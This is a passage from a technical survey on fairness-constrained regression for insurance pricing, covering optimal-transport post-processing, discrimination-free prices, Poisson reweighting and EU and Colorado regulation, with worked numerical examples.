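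Predictions are randomised here too, so a customer who asks twice may get two different premiums. Fairlearn stores the models and their weights as `predictors_` and `weights_`, so the user can compute the weighted average prediction instead.

### Averaging the models into one

For mean parity and bounded group loss, that average is safe. Let the mixture draw model f_t with probability q_t, and define the deterministic model

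f̄(x) = Σ q_t · f_t(x).

Its average prediction in group a is

E[f̄(X) | A = a] = Σ q_t · E[f_t(X) | A = a],

which is exactly the mixture's average for that group. Any gap between the groups therefore stays the same, and if the mixture satisfies mean parity, so does f̄.

The argument for group losses uses convexity. A loss is convex in the prediction if the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses, as is true of squared and absolute error. For each person,

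ℓ(Y, f̄(X)) ≤ Σ q_t · ℓ(Y, f_t(X)).

Averaging both sides over group a shows that f̄'s loss in the group is at most the mixture's, so f̄ meets the limit ζ_a if the mixture does. Averaging over everyone shows that f̄'s overall loss is also at most the mixture's.

For squared error the saving has a simple formula:

Σ q_t · (Y − f_t)² = (Y − f̄)² + Σ q_t · (f_t − f̄)².

The last term is the variance of the random quote. If two equally likely models would charge a customer 300 and 400, always charging 350 reduces that customer's expected squared error by 2,500, whatever the claims turn out to be.

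Averaging linear models gives another linear model, with one set of coefficients to publish or submit to a regulator. With boosted trees or neural networks, the insurer has to keep every model that has positive weight and average their predictions. For models that multiply rating factors together, averaging the coefficients does not give the average of the predictions, so the proof does not cover that shortcut.

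Neither step of the proof works for demographic parity, which depends on whether each prediction reaches a threshold. That yes/no answer is neither linear nor convex in the prediction, so in the previous section's example, averaging two models that each satisfied parity produced scores that did not. An insurer that wants one fixed price per customer and the same distribution of prices in each group must either keep one random draw for each customer or correct the averaged predictions afterwards.

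## Correcting predictions after training instead

An insurer that will have to correct its predictions anyway may not need the exponentiated-gradient loop. It can train one ordinary model and adjust only its predictions. For squared error, the best correction has an explicit formula. In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) derived it from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible.

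### Matching people by rank

The correction finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the prediction at that rank in every group, and averages those predictions in proportion to group size:

g(x, a) = Σ_b p_b · Q_b(F_a(f(x, a))).

Here f is the trained model, p_b is group b's share of the population, and F_a(z) is the share of group a whose predictions are at most z. The quantile function Q_b(u) gives the prediction at rank u in group b.

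The insurer from the previous section has 60% of its customers in group a and 40% in group b. Suppose its model makes three different predictions in each group, each for a third of that group's customers.

| Rank within group | Prediction, group a | Prediction, group b | Corrected prediction, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 300 | 200 | 260 |
| Middle third | 350 | 300 | 330 |
| Highest third | 550 | 400 | 490 |

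The first corrected value is 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 200 = 260. Both groups now have the same distribution of premiums, and the overall average is still 360, so the insurer collects the same total.

Keeping everyone in order minimises the total squared change. Moving group a's 300 to 260 and its 350 to 330 gives a total of 2,000, while moving 300 to 330 and 350 to 260 gives 9,000. At each rank, the weighted average of the two groups' predictions has the lowest weighted squared distance from them. The resulting distribution is the *Wasserstein barycenter* of the groups' distributions, meaning the one with the smallest weighted average of squared transport distances to them.

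If the original model predicts expected costs perfectly, parity increases squared error by exactly that smallest average, here 2,800. In the previous section, mean parity increased it by 2,400 for groups with the same averages. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) builds on this equality between the smallest average and the increase in error to enforce a causal definition of fairness.

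### One model, but a different rule for each group

The insurer trains once and has no slack, multiplier cap or learning rate to set. Each customer gets one fixed price if the predictions vary continuously. Parity is exact if the insurer knows the true distributions of predictions. It can estimate those distributions from features and group membership alone, so it can use records of customers whose claims it does not yet know.

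With a finite sample, some disparity remains. Chzhen and colleagues prove that the expected gap between two groups, measured by Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of unlabelled records in the smaller group. This bound is about 6 percentage points for 10,000 records and 30 for 400. It holds for any base model, however poor, whereas the 2019 reduction's guarantee assumes an exact base learner.

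If a tree model gives 30% of a group the same prediction, those customers have no well-defined order. The 2020 procedure breaks these ties by adding a tiny random number to each prediction. This preserves parity but spreads the tied customers across 30% of the ranks, so their corrected prices can differ a lot.

The formula's main drawback is that it needs each person's group at prediction time and applies a different rule to each group. In the table, a customer with an expected cost of 300 pays 260 in group a and 330 in group b, a difference that an insurer may have trouble defending legally. Chzhen and colleagues justify the rule with the example of salaries, arguing that two candidates who hold the same rank in their own groups should earn the same. This argument is persuasive if the market underpays one group, but less so if the groups really differ in what the model predicts.

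*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* adds that optimal-transport corrections can be sensitive to outliers and heavy tails and may behave poorly when groups are very unequal in size. A small group has few records at its top ranks, and the averaging passes any error there to everyone at the same rank in the other groups.

### A direct comparison with the reduction

The 2020 paper compared the rank correction with the 2019 reduction on five data sets, using random forests and 30 random splits into training and test data.

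| Data set | Squared error: uncorrected / reduction / rank correction | Gap in points: uncorrected / reduction / rank correction |
|---|---|---|
| Communities and crime | 0.020 / 0.029 / 0.033 | 45 / 13 / 8 |
| Law school | 0.046 / 0.050 / 0.064 | 11 / 4 / 2 |
| National youth survey | 0.055 / 0.065 / 0.070 | 55 / 7 / 3 |
| Portuguese school students | 3.59 / 3.87 / 4.18 | 45 / 7 / 2 |
| University students | 1.31 / 1.40 / 1.49 | 10 / 2 / 1 |

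On average, the rank correction had about 12% more error than the reduction and a gap about 53% smaller. Neither method beat the other on both measures for any data set. The table compares the methods at different points on the trade-off, so it doesn't show which would have the lower error at an equal gap. Cruz and Hardt found the same problem in studies of classification.

The smallest reported gaps, 7 and 2 points, also look implausible. The school data has 649 students, so each test set had about 195. By the same calculation as for the 2019 experiments, even a perfectly fair model would typically show a gap of about 12 points on a test set that small. The errors in this table therefore deserve more weight than the gaps.

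### Correcting without the protected attribute

The 2024 method of Chzhen and colleagues does not need the protected attribute at prediction time. The user first trains two ordinary models on labelled data. One estimates the expected outcome η(x), and the other estimates τ_a(x), the probability that someone with features x belongs to group a. Predictions can only take values on a grid, as in the 2019 algorithm, and each grid value y has a cost for each person:

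(η(x) − y)² + Σ_a λ_{a,y} · (τ_a(x)/p_a − 1).

The net multiplier λ_{a,y} is positive when too many members of group a receive the value y. The sum is the reduction's fairness penalty, averaged over the groups the person might belong to. The method then draws a value at random, with probability proportional to exp(−β · cost). When β is large, it almost always draws the value with the lowest cost.

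Suppose the grid is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and too many people in group a and too few in group b receive 0.5. The net multipliers at 0.5 are 0.03 and −0.03. Two people have the same expected outcome, 0.35, but live in different postcodes.

| Postcode | Cost of 0.25 | Cost of 0.5 | Chance of receiving 0.5 (β = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% group b | 0.0100 | −0.0275 | 98% |
| 20% group b | 0.0100 | 0.0475 | 2% |

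Their actual groups make no difference. Like the reduction, the method relies on proxies, but here the guess about group membership is explicit.

The algorithm finds the multipliers by minimising a *dual* function, which depends only on them. The random draw makes this function smooth as well as convex. Its slope with respect to each multiplier equals the slack minus the violation of that multiplier's constraint, so moving the slopes towards their values at the minimum also removes the violations. Chzhen and colleagues therefore control the size of the gradient instead of how close the function is to its minimum. One person's features give a noisy estimate of every slope, so the algorithm can process unlabelled records one at a time without storing them.

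If η and τ are exact, unfairness and excess error both shrink roughly like 1/√T, where T is the number of unlabelled records. Errors in τ are divided by the group's size and added to the unfairness bound. If the estimated probabilities are typically off by 2 percentage points, the bound loosens by about 6 points for two equal groups, but by 40 points when one group makes up 5% of the population. The reduction avoids this problem because it uses each person's recorded group in training.

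The random draw also adds noise to the predictions. For 10,000 records, the theory sets β at about 94, which gives the noise a standard deviation of about 0.07 on outcomes scaled to lie between −1 and 1. For an insurer whose premiums span a range of 2,000, that standard deviation is about 73 per quote. The slack applies to each grid value separately, so with 41 values and a slack of 1 point, the share of a group above some threshold could differ from the overall share by as much as 20 points. The 2019 reduction limits that difference directly.

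The 2024 method did at least as well as the reduction in the experiments described earlier. The reduction's runs took 13.5 hours for five slacks, with ten repetitions of each. When the slack changes, the 2024 method only has to find new multipliers.

### When correcting afterwards is optimal

An algorithm is *minimax optimal* if no other has a lower worst-case error over a stated set of possible data distributions. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) gives conditions under which training an ordinary model and then correcting its predictions is provably minimax optimal, up to a constant factor, among methods that reach exact parity as the amount of data grows.

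The proof compares ordinary regression within each group to the problem of learning the functions that move each group's predictions to the common distribution. The best fair method has a worst-case error at least as large as that of ordinary regression in a single group. The corrected model's worst-case error is at most a constant times the sum of the errors from the two problems. If regression is the harder problem, the upper and lower bounds shrink at the same rate. It is often plausible that regression is harder, because it may depend on dozens of features while each correction is an increasing function of one number.

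The result means that improvements in ordinary regression carry over to fair regression. It assumes that the learner knows nothing in advance about how the groups differ, and that the corrections never stretch or compress predictions too sharply. It also requires the protected attribute at prediction time. The result concerns rates, so the reduction could still do better on a particular data set.

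### Losses other than squared error

A weighted average of predictions is not always best for other losses. Feng and colleagues keep the ranking step but replace the average with a second regression. They fit a single increasing curve that predicts the outcome from a person's rank within their group, using the user's chosen loss. Ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in every group, so any such curve satisfies parity.

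For squared error and for the cross-entropy loss used in yes/no prediction, the best curve is again the weighted average. Absolute error generally has no such formula. For Poisson regression, which predicts counts such as insurance claims, the best curve is the weighted average of the expected counts, not of their logarithms, which many Poisson models work with. If two equally large groups have expected counts of 1 and 4 at the same rank, the best fair prediction is 2.5 claims. Averaging the logarithms would give 2, which understates the total by a fifth.

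Feng and colleagues tested the method on the crime data with four racial groups, predicting the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the crime rate. The method had a lower prediction loss than an earlier post-processing method for percentiles and kept disparity low. They also used data on 12,766 people from a US health and retirement survey to predict how many daily activities each person needed help with, and compared the results with standard Poisson regression. Neither experiment included the reduction.

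### Closing only part of the gap

*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* derives the best correction when the user tolerates some difference between two groups. The correction leaves the weighted average at each rank unchanged and shrinks only the gap between the groups. How the gap shrinks depends on how the user measures it. In the insurance example, the gaps at the three ranks are 100, 50 and 150. Halving each measure gives the following results.

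| Measure to halve | Rule | Gaps left | Increase in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | Subtract 50 from each gap | 50, 0, 100 | 600 |
| Root-mean-square gap | Halve each gap | 50, 25, 75 | 700 |
| Largest gap | Cap each gap at 75 | 75, 50, 75 | 500 |
| Exact parity | Remove every gap | 0, 0, 0 | 2,800 |

Halving every gap reduces accuracy by a quarter as much as removing the gaps entirely, because the loss grows with the square of the change. The paper's simulations with random forests followed this pattern closely on new data. In a simulation where the groups differed mostly in the upper tail, capping the largest gaps left about 62% of the ranks unchanged.

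Some users care only about high predictions. A hospital that gives extra monitoring to high-risk patients has little reason to equalise scores among people it will not monitor. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, enforce parity only above a threshold. If the insurer sets the threshold at 400 and keeps a third of each group above it, the top premiums become 490 and the others do not change. Squared error rises by 1,800, and customers with an expected cost of 300 pay 300 in either group. However, predictions can bunch just above the threshold.

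The experiments compared this method with two baselines, an uncorrected random forest and the full correction. On the law school, crime and California housing data, its error was between theirs. Unlike the 2019 reduction, it doesn't use a grid, but it requires the protected attribute at prediction time.

Parity at only a few chosen thresholds is weaker still. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* supports it by citing EU and UK pay-transparency rules, which require employers to report medians and quartiles. In the insurance example, two thirds of each group already have predictions below 380, so parity at that threshold requires no change to the predictions, even though the two groups' top premiums are 550 and 400.

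The paper's correction chooses predictions from a grid of K values and uses N unlabelled records to set the multipliers. For any base model, the unfairness is provably at most of order 1/√N + K²/N. With a grid of 40 values, the guarantee is therefore useful only if N is much larger than 1,600. The correction uses the protected attribute at prediction time.

### Choosing between correction and reduction

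If a company already has an accurate model and the law allows it to use group membership in each prediction, the rank correction is the natural starting point. It takes little computation, and the company can relax it with a tolerance or a threshold if exact parity reduces accuracy too much. A company that needs one fixed price per customer has another reason to prefer it if its predictions have few ties.

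When the protected attribute is unavailable at prediction time, the choice of method depends largely on how well the company can estimate group membership. When the estimates are good and there are plenty of unlabelled records, the 2024 method is much faster than the reduction and has matched its accuracy on small data sets. When the minority group is small and hard to identify from the features, the 2024 method's fairness guarantee weakens quickly, and the reduction is worth the extra computing time.

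The reduction also suits users who must choose from a limited family of models. The optimality results for post-processing assume a good estimate of the expected outcome, which a simple linear model may not provide. The reduction can find the best fair mixture of models within the family, but only if its base learner is close to exact. It also handles a wider range of losses without needing the protected attribute at prediction time, whereas the 2024 guarantees cover squared error.

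Matching distributions is not suited to bounded group loss. In the insurance example, the rank correction moves predictions further from expected costs in group b than in group a, so group b, the smaller group, loses more accuracy. A company that wants to cap the error in each group needs the reduction's weighted training instead.

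## What demographic parity means for an insurance price

The methods described so far can equalise insurance premiums across groups, but actuaries, regulators and consumer advocates disagree about whether insurers should do so. They disagree mainly about the *pure premium*, the expected claims cost of a policy before expenses, profit and commercial adjustments. For example, a driver with a 5% chance of a claim next year and an average claim of 8,000 has a pure premium of 400. A price is *actuarially fair* if it matches the customer's expected loss, E[Y | X, A].

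Demographic parity requires the distribution of pure premiums to be the same across groups, while mean parity requires only equal averages. Insurance papers often don't distinguish the two. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) defines demographic parity as equal average premiums and says this implies that prices are independent of the protected attribute, but groups with equal averages can still have different price distributions.

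Actuaries focus on parity partly because the alternatives are awkward to use. Equalized odds would compare customers with the same claims, but claims depend heavily on chance, as Xin and Huang (2024) point out in *Antidiscrimination Insurance Pricing*. A careless driver who had no accidents this year would be grouped with careful drivers who had none.

Final prices can also violate parity when pure premiums satisfy it, because some insurers charge more to people who are unlikely to switch. According to Xin and Huang, around 20 US states have banned this kind of price optimisation since 2015. Since January 2022, UK rules have prohibited insurers from charging renewing customers more than new customers with the same risk.

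### The actuarial objection

In the earlier insurance example, customers in group a (60% of all customers) cost an average of 400 a year each, and those in group b cost 300. If the insurer charges everyone 360, each group b customer pays an average of 60 a year more than they cost, which subsidises group a.

A competitor can now offer group b a price of 320, which saves those customers 40 and still exceeds their expected claims. If half of them leave, the insurer's average cost per remaining customer rises to 375, and it must raise its price to match. That gives the rest of group b more reason to leave. Once they have all left, group a pays 400 and no longer receives a subsidy. Economists call this process *adverse selection*.

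Risk-based prices also give people a reason to avoid losses. This argument is weak for a protected attribute such as ethnicity, which people can't change to lower their premium. It is stronger for features such as mileage, because if one group drives more, parity partly cancels the extra charge for driving more.

How many customers leave depends on their alternatives. If the law applies to every insurer and cover is compulsory, group b has no cheaper option. But each insurer still loses 40 on every customer in group a, so it has an incentive to attract fewer of them. Irish health insurers charge uniform premiums within each plan, and a scheme compensates insurers whose customers cost more to cover. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* warns that fairness across the market may suffer if that scheme is weak.

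Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, study tariffs that sort customers into price classes. They prove that the classes can be only so similar in their mix of protected groups while everyone still pays their own risk price. Beyond that limit, some prices must depart from risk, whatever algorithm sets them. They also distinguish an insurer's current customers from the people to whom it will offer the tariff. A tariff can satisfy parity in one population and violate it in the other, which matters if imposing parity changes who buys.

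### The case for parity

An accurate forecast can pass on the effects of past injustice. US insurers use credit information because it predicts claims, but the Consumer Federation of America (2021) objects that pricing on credit scores tends to raise premiums for consumers of colour. In *What is fair?*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) raise a similar concern about data from devices that record how people drive. Night-time driving may predict accidents, but who drives at night can depend on past limits on where people could work and live.

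In such a case, race may add nothing to the forecast once the insurer has the driving data. A method that only stops the insurer from guessing race would then leave the price gap unchanged, while demographic parity would close it.

The data can also misrepresent a group's risk. If an insurer has had few customers from a group, its estimates for that group are less certain, so it may add a larger safety margin to the group's prices even if their average claims are no higher.

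The two problems support parity in different ways. If the records overstate a group's costs, equalising prices may bring them closer to the true costs and may involve no subsidy. If the group does cost more because of past disadvantage, parity is a subsidy, and its supporters have to explain why other customers should pay for it. They usually appeal to *solidarity*, the idea that people should share risks they did not choose. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, cite evidence that the public accepts some cross-subsidy as long as prices still broadly reflect risk.

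Parity is a crude way to deliver such a subsidy, though, because it lowers prices even for well-off members of the group that costs more to insure and raises them even for poor members of the other group.

### Proxy discrimination and demographic disparity

Lindholm and colleagues distinguish two problems that people often treat as one. *Demographic disparity* is a difference between the groups' premiums. *Proxy discrimination* is a fault in the insurer's price calculation, which uses permitted features to infer the protected attribute.

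One formal test for proxy discrimination compares two portfolios of customers that differ only in the association between features and group. Both portfolios have the same group sizes, the same share of customers with each set of features, and the same distribution of claims for each combination of features and group. A pricing rule avoids proxy discrimination if it gives a customer with features x the same price in either portfolio.

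Suppose half of an insurer's customers live in district 1, where 80% belong to group a, and half in district 2, where 20% do. The "blind" price is each district's average cost, calculated without using A. The table also includes the discrimination-free price, which the next subsection defines.

| | Cost depends only on district | Cost depends on district and group |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost in district 1, a / b | 440 / 440 | 400 / 300 |
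| Expected cost in district 2, a / b | 340 / 340 | 460 / 360 |
| Blind price, district 1 / district 2 | 440 / 340 | 380 / 380 |
| Average blind price, a / b | 420 / 360 | 380 / 380 |
| Discrimination-free price, district 1 / district 2 | 440 / 340 | 350 / 410 |
| Average discrimination-free price, a / b | 420 / 360 | 362 / 398 |

When cost depends only on the district, the blind price has a disparity of 60 but no proxy discrimination. If people moved until both districts were evenly mixed, the prices would still be 440 and 340.

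When cost depends on both district and group, everyone pays a blind price of 380, so full demographic parity holds. But the blind price involves proxy discrimination. Members of either group are 60 cheaper to insure in district 1 than in district 2, yet district 1 residents pay the same price because most of them belong to the group that costs more. If the districts became evenly mixed, the blind prices would change to 350 in district 1 and 410 in district 2, although nobody's expected cost had changed.

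Proxy discrimination occurs only when the features carry information about A and A affects expected cost even after the insurer accounts for the features. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) uses the same two conditions. Neither condition concerns the average price each group pays, so an insurer's pricing can involve proxy discrimination without unequal average prices, or the reverse.

### The discrimination-free price

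To remove the inference, Lindholm and colleagues replace one factor in the formula for the blind price, the customer's estimated group membership P(A = a | X). The *discrimination-free price* uses the same group weights for everyone:

h*(x) = Σₐ E[Y | X = x, A = a] · P*(A = a).

The insurer can set P* to the groups' shares of its portfolio. In the example, each share is 50%, so the price in district 1 is 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 300 = 350.

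In the last row of the table, removing proxy discrimination turns equal average prices into a gap of 36. Group b pays more, even though it costs less on average (348, compared with 412 for group a), because most of group b lives in district 2, which is more expensive for everyone.

The insurer needs A to train the model but not to quote a price. It can fit a model that includes A and then average that model's predictions over the groups. Alternatively, it can run a single weighted regression without A as an input, giving each customer the weight

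P(A = a) / P(A = a | X = x).

In district 1, the weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for members of group a and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for members of group b, so the two groups count equally. Like the exponentiated-gradient reduction, this approach works with a base learner that accepts weights, but it fixes the weights before training and so needs no loop of reweighting and retraining. The accuracy of the weights depends on how well the insurer can estimate P(A | X).

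Discrimination-free prices are less accurate than blind ones and may not cover total claims. Lindholm and colleagues simulated health insurance in which women aged 20 to 40 cost more and the female customers were younger on average than the male ones. The mean squared error was 100 for prices using age and sex, 197 for blind prices and 218 for discrimination-free prices. The average discrimination-free premium was 39.63, about 4% less than average claims of 41.25, so the insurer would have to raise prices to break even. The shortfall arises because the cost difference between the sexes varies with age. In the district example, that difference is 100 in both districts, and the premiums cover the claims exactly.

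Lindholm and colleagues conclude that demographic parity is not a reasonable requirement for insurance portfolios. One practical reason is that parity depends on who an insurer's customers are, so of two companies with identical price lists, one could comply while the other does not. For both to comply, they would have to treat the same features differently from each other. A regulator could weaken this objection by measuring parity on a common reference population, as the framework of Hansen and colleagues allows. Lindholm and colleagues still want insurers to monitor disparities, because of cases like the driving data.

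### Matching fairness criteria to regulation

Xin and Huang arrange insurance rules by strictness and connect them to fairness criteria. Some of the main steps are as follows.

| Kind of rule | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a protected attribute's effect | US health insurers can charge older adults at most three times the price for a 21-year-old | None |
| Ban on using the attribute | EU ban on pricing by sex | Fairness through unawareness |
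| Disparate impact standard | US employment and housing law | Demographic parity |
| Community rating | Australian private health insurance | One price for everyone |

Regulators can restrict proxies, an option between banning the attribute and applying a disparate impact standard. New South Wales, for example, has five zones for compulsory motor injury insurance, and insurers cannot vary prices by location within a zone.

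*Conditional demographic parity* includes many of the rules between unawareness and full demographic parity. It requires prices to be independent of A among people who share the same values of certain "legitimate" features. It reduces to unawareness if every permitted feature is legitimate, and to full demographic parity if none is. In the first column of the district table, prices of 440 and 340 pass if district is a legitimate feature and fail if it is not.

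The regulator therefore has to decide which features belong on the list, and people will disagree. In a motor insurance example, Xin and Huang treat the number of car thefts in an area as legitimate and a driver's speeding tickets as not. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* proposes auditing the premiums customers face for conditional parity and proxy discrimination. It links the test for proxies to the legal doctrine of indirect discrimination.

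A model can achieve demographic parity by using A in ways that another rule forbids. Xin and Huang's parity model first removes information about A from the other features, which requires knowing A for every new customer, so an insurer that cannot use A in a quote cannot use the model. The rank correction from the previous section has the same problem. It resembles "race norming", which the US Department of Labor promoted from 1981. Race norming converted test scores into ranks within the candidate's own racial group, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned it for employment tests.

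### Two pricing criteria from 2026

Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, constrain how a price responds to small changes in the protected attribute. The insurer first models losses using all the data, including A. It then looks for adjusted probabilities, as close as possible to the real ones, that meet two conditions for customers with features x:

- Scaling A up or down by a tiny proportion has no effect on the price.
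- The expected loss stays the same as under the real probabilities.

A pure premium is the expected loss given x, so the second condition already forces any solution to equal the blind price and keep whatever proxy discrimination that price contains. The method is meant for prices with a loading for risk, such as those based on the worst 5% of outcomes. Miao and Pesenti leave indirect discrimination to future work.

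Miao and Pesenti's measure of sensitivity also depends on how the insurer codes the groups. Suppose two equally large groups cost 300 and 400, and a linear model describes the difference. Coding the groups as 0 and 1 gives a sensitivity of 50, while coding them as −1 and 1 gives zero, although the costs are the same. With several protected attributes, there may be no single set of adjusted probabilities that works for all of them. Miao and Pesenti then find a separate set for each attribute and combine them.

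Zhang, Liu and Shi instead limit the ratio between prices. Within each class of people with identical permitted features, the lowest premium must be at least α times the highest. Each class's premiums must also cover its expected claims, so that no class subsidises another. The method minimises squared error subject to these limits.

In district 1 of the second example, the groups cost 400 and 300, a ratio of 0.75. Setting α = 0.9 brings the prices to about 389 and 350. At α = 0 each group pays its own cost, and at α = 1 everyone in the district pays 380, which is the blind price. A higher α therefore reduces direct differences between the groups but never removes proxy discrimination. It also does not produce parity, because it puts no limit on how much prices differ between districts. For any α below 1, the insurer may need to know the customer's group to quote a price.

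### What the law requires

None of three prominent sets of rules in the EU and Colorado requires demographic parity. They differ in how they treat the protected attribute.

| Rules | Protected attribute in training | Protected attribute at prediction time |
|---|---|---|
| EU rule on sex | Generally possible, if individual prices do not differ by sex | No |
| EU AI Act | Possible, with strict conditions for data such as ethnicity | No separate ban, but other EU law applies |
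| Colorado insurance rules | No specific provision in Regulation 10-1-1 | Pricing by race would be hard to reconcile with the ban on unfair discrimination |

EU Directive 2004/113/EC originally let member states allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums if accurate data supported the difference. In the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, the European Court of Justice struck down that exemption with effect from 21 December 2012. Insurers must now charge the same price to a man and a woman who are otherwise identical, but the average prices for men and women can still differ. For example, under the European Commission's guidelines on the ruling, insurers may use engine size to set prices even if men tend to drive more powerful cars.

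Insurers can still use data on sex at the aggregate level, which allows discrimination-free prices. A correction that applies different formulas to men and women violates the rule. The reduction avoids this problem if the finished model does not take sex as an input, although it may still shift prices through proxies for sex. EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination, but Xin and Huang found no jurisdiction with an explicit legal framework for assessing it in insurance.

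The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are used for risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance. This classification does not cover motor and home insurance. Providers of high-risk systems must check their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to reduce them. They must also document the system and allow for human oversight. The Act sets no limit on differences between groups' premiums.

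For high-risk systems, the Act lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That could cover a reduction that uses ethnicity only in training. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), bans unfair discrimination by race, religion, sex, disability and several other characteristics. It covers algorithms and outside data as well as deliberate decisions. Under the statutory definition, which the American Academy of Actuaries quotes, discrimination is unfair only if the data or model correlates with a protected characteristic, its use has a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, and the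 outcome exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs. A premium gap that tracks expected claims can therefore be lawful. Xin and Huang consider the definition consistent with conditional demographic parity.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the detailed requirements from life insurers to health insurers and insurers of private cars. Insurers that use outside data such as credit scores, location or purchasing habits must have a system for finding and correcting unfair discrimination by race. The board must oversee it, and an officer must sign an annual report. Insurers remain responsible for models they buy from other companies.

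The regulation does not include a numerical test. The Division published a draft testing regulation for life insurance underwriting in September 2023 (Locke Lord, *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination*, 2023). It had not adopted testing standards by June 2026, so insurers did not have to describe such tests in their annual reports (ResourcePro, *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*). These rules are separate from Colorado's general AI law, which the state replaced in May 2026 with a version that requires compliance from 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026).

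Most US insurers do not know their customers' race. To test for disparities or train a model under a fairness constraint, they would usually have to estimate it, for example from surnames and addresses. A Colorado insurer using the reduction would need to choose its own constraint and slack, and apply them to these estimated groups.

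## The method applied to pricing

An insurer has to fit the reduction to claims data whichever constraint it chooses, and claims data differ greatly from the grades and probabilities in the 2019 experiments. Most policies have no claim. In one of the two 100,000-policy motor data sets in *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022), 87.7% of policies had no third-party claim, 10.4% had one and 1.9% had two or more. Claim amounts vary widely, as does *exposure*, the share of a year for which a policy was in force. The premiums together also have to cover the claims.

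### Mean parity for claim counts

Poisson regression is a standard model for claim counts. As an earlier section showed, imposing mean parity on it only requires a new weight and target for each example, and exposure fits into the same conversion. If a policy has exposure e and a predicted frequency of f claims a year, the loss for N actual claims is e·f − N·log f, leaving out terms that don't depend on f. With a charge of δ for each expected claim, it becomes

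e·f − N·log f + δ·e·f = e(1 + δ) · [f − (N/(e(1 + δ))) · log f].

The weight is e(1 + δ) and the target is N/(e(1 + δ)), where 1 + δ must again be positive. With δ = 0.25, a full-year policy with one claim has a weight of 1.25 and a target of 0.8.

The conversion keeps the claims the same and changes only how long the policy appears to have run, here 15 months instead of 12. Suppose two groups have equal total exposure, with 10 claims per 100 policy-years in group a and 6 in group b. Charges of 0.25 and −0.25 increase group a's exposure by a quarter and reduce group b's by a quarter. If the model can use group membership, it now predicts 8 claims per 100 policy-years for both groups.

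These averages weight each policy by its exposure, so the formula for δ must use each group's share of exposure instead of its share of people. If an insurer counts every policy equally, the conversion changes and the apparent exposure becomes e + δ. With δ = −0.25, any policy that ran for less than three months has a negative apparent exposure, which the software will reject.

Total premiums also need checking against total claims. A Poisson regression with an intercept and the usual logarithmic link makes total predictions equal total claims, but here it does so using the altered exposures. With the real exposures, the totals match only when the groups' averages are exactly equal, because the charges then cancel. In the example, charges of 0.1 and −0.1 give predictions of 9.09 and 6.67. Their average is 7.88 instead of 8, so premiums fall 1.5% short. Raising every premium by the same percentage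 fixes the shortfall and keeps the ratio between the groups' averages.

Weak proxies cause more trouble. Suppose the model can use only the district. District 1 has 10 claims per 100 policy-years and district 2 has 6, whatever the driver's group. The districts have equal exposure, and group a accounts for 55% of it in district 1 and 45% in district 2. Equal average predictions for the two groups then require a prediction of 8 in both districts. This takes charges of 2.5 for group a and −2.5 for group b, so 1 + δ is −1.5 for group b.

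The insurer can avoid the negative weights by merging policies with identical features into one row before fitting. In district 1 the merged exposure is 0.55 × 3.5 − 0.45 × 1.5 = 1.25 times the real one, and in district 2 it is 0.75 times, both positive. This works for a traditional tariff with a limited number of rating cells, but few policies match when there are many continuous features.

### From claim counts to premiums

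Insurers often predict the number of claims and the cost per claim separately, then multiply the two. Even if both predictions have equal averages across groups, the average premiums can still differ.

| Customers | Claims per year | Cost per claim | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, first half | 0.04 | 500 | 20 |
| Group a, second half | 0.12 | 1,500 | 180 |
| Group b, first half | 0.04 | 1,500 | 60 |
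| Group b, second half | 0.12 | 500 | 60 |

Both groups average 0.08 claims a year and 1,000 per claim, yet the average premium is 100 in group a and 60 in group b. The constraint should therefore apply to the premium itself. The Poisson loss accepts any non-negative number, so the insurer can replace N with the year's total claims cost and use the same conversion. Gamma regression, a common model for cost per claim, has no equivalent conversion, because adding δ·f to its loss does not give another gamma loss.

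*Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* deals with a similar problem in policies that depend on several transitions, such as from healthy to ill. One version of its method trains a separate network for each transition, with an adversary trained to predict the sensitive attribute from that network's output. The aim is for prices to be independent of the attribute at each age. But the combined outputs can depend on the attribute even if each output alone does not, so it would be sensible to test the final price as well.

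Full demographic parity is harder still because the 2019 guarantees cover only Lipschitz losses, a restriction that Feng and colleagues also note, and the Poisson loss is not Lipschitz near zero. For a policy with one claim, the slope of the Poisson loss includes the term 1/f, where f is the predicted frequency. This term is 20 at f = 0.05 and grows without limit as f approaches zero. Squared error on rescaled costs avoids this, but the grid becomes a problem, as the next data set shows.

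### The glass-breakage study

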